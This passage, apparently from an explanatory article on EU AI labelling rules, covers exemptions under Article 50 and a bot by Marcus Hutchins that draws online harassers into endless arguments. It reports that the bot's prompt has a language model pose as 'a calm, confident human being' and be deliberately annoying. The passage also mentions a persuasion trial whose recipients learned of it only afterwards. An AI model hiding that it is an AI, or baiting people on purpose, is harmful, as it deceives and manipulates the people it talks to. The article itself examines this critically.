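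Platforms that only carry other people's AI-generated replies don't have to label them, although the European Commission encourages platforms to keep existing labels. Systems built and used solely for scientific research are also exempt. Article 50 might therefore still allow a trial like the one by Bär and colleagues, whose recipients learned about the experiment only afterwards, but research ethics and data protection law would still apply.

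### A bot that keeps harassers busy

*WannaCry Hero Builds AI Bot to Trap Internet Trolls in Endless Arguments* (Tech Times UK, October 2026) describes a bot built by Marcus Hutchins, a British security expert who helped stop the WannaCry cyberattack in 2017. The bot is meant to keep harassers arguing, rather than persuade them, so that they have less time for people whom the abuse would hurt more. When someone posts a mean comment, Hutchins reads the account's history. If the person looks like a serial harasser, he adds them to a list, and a language model answers their later comments.

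Hutchins chooses the accounts by hand, which avoids most of the base-rate problem, but anyone he misjudges could spend days arguing with a program. The prompt describes the model as "a calm, confident human being" that should be as annoying as possible while keeping the troll engaged. A provider who offered such a bot in the EU would have to make it disclose that it is an AI. Users might then stop arguing, although one carried on after Hutchins told them they were arguing with a bot.

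In a three-day test, another user spent about 20 minutes a day on the argument. This would be a failure by the usual standards of counter-speech, since the harasser keeps posting and other readers see a longer quarrel. It meets Hutchins's own standard only if the user would otherwise have spent that time abusing someone else, which the test did not measure.
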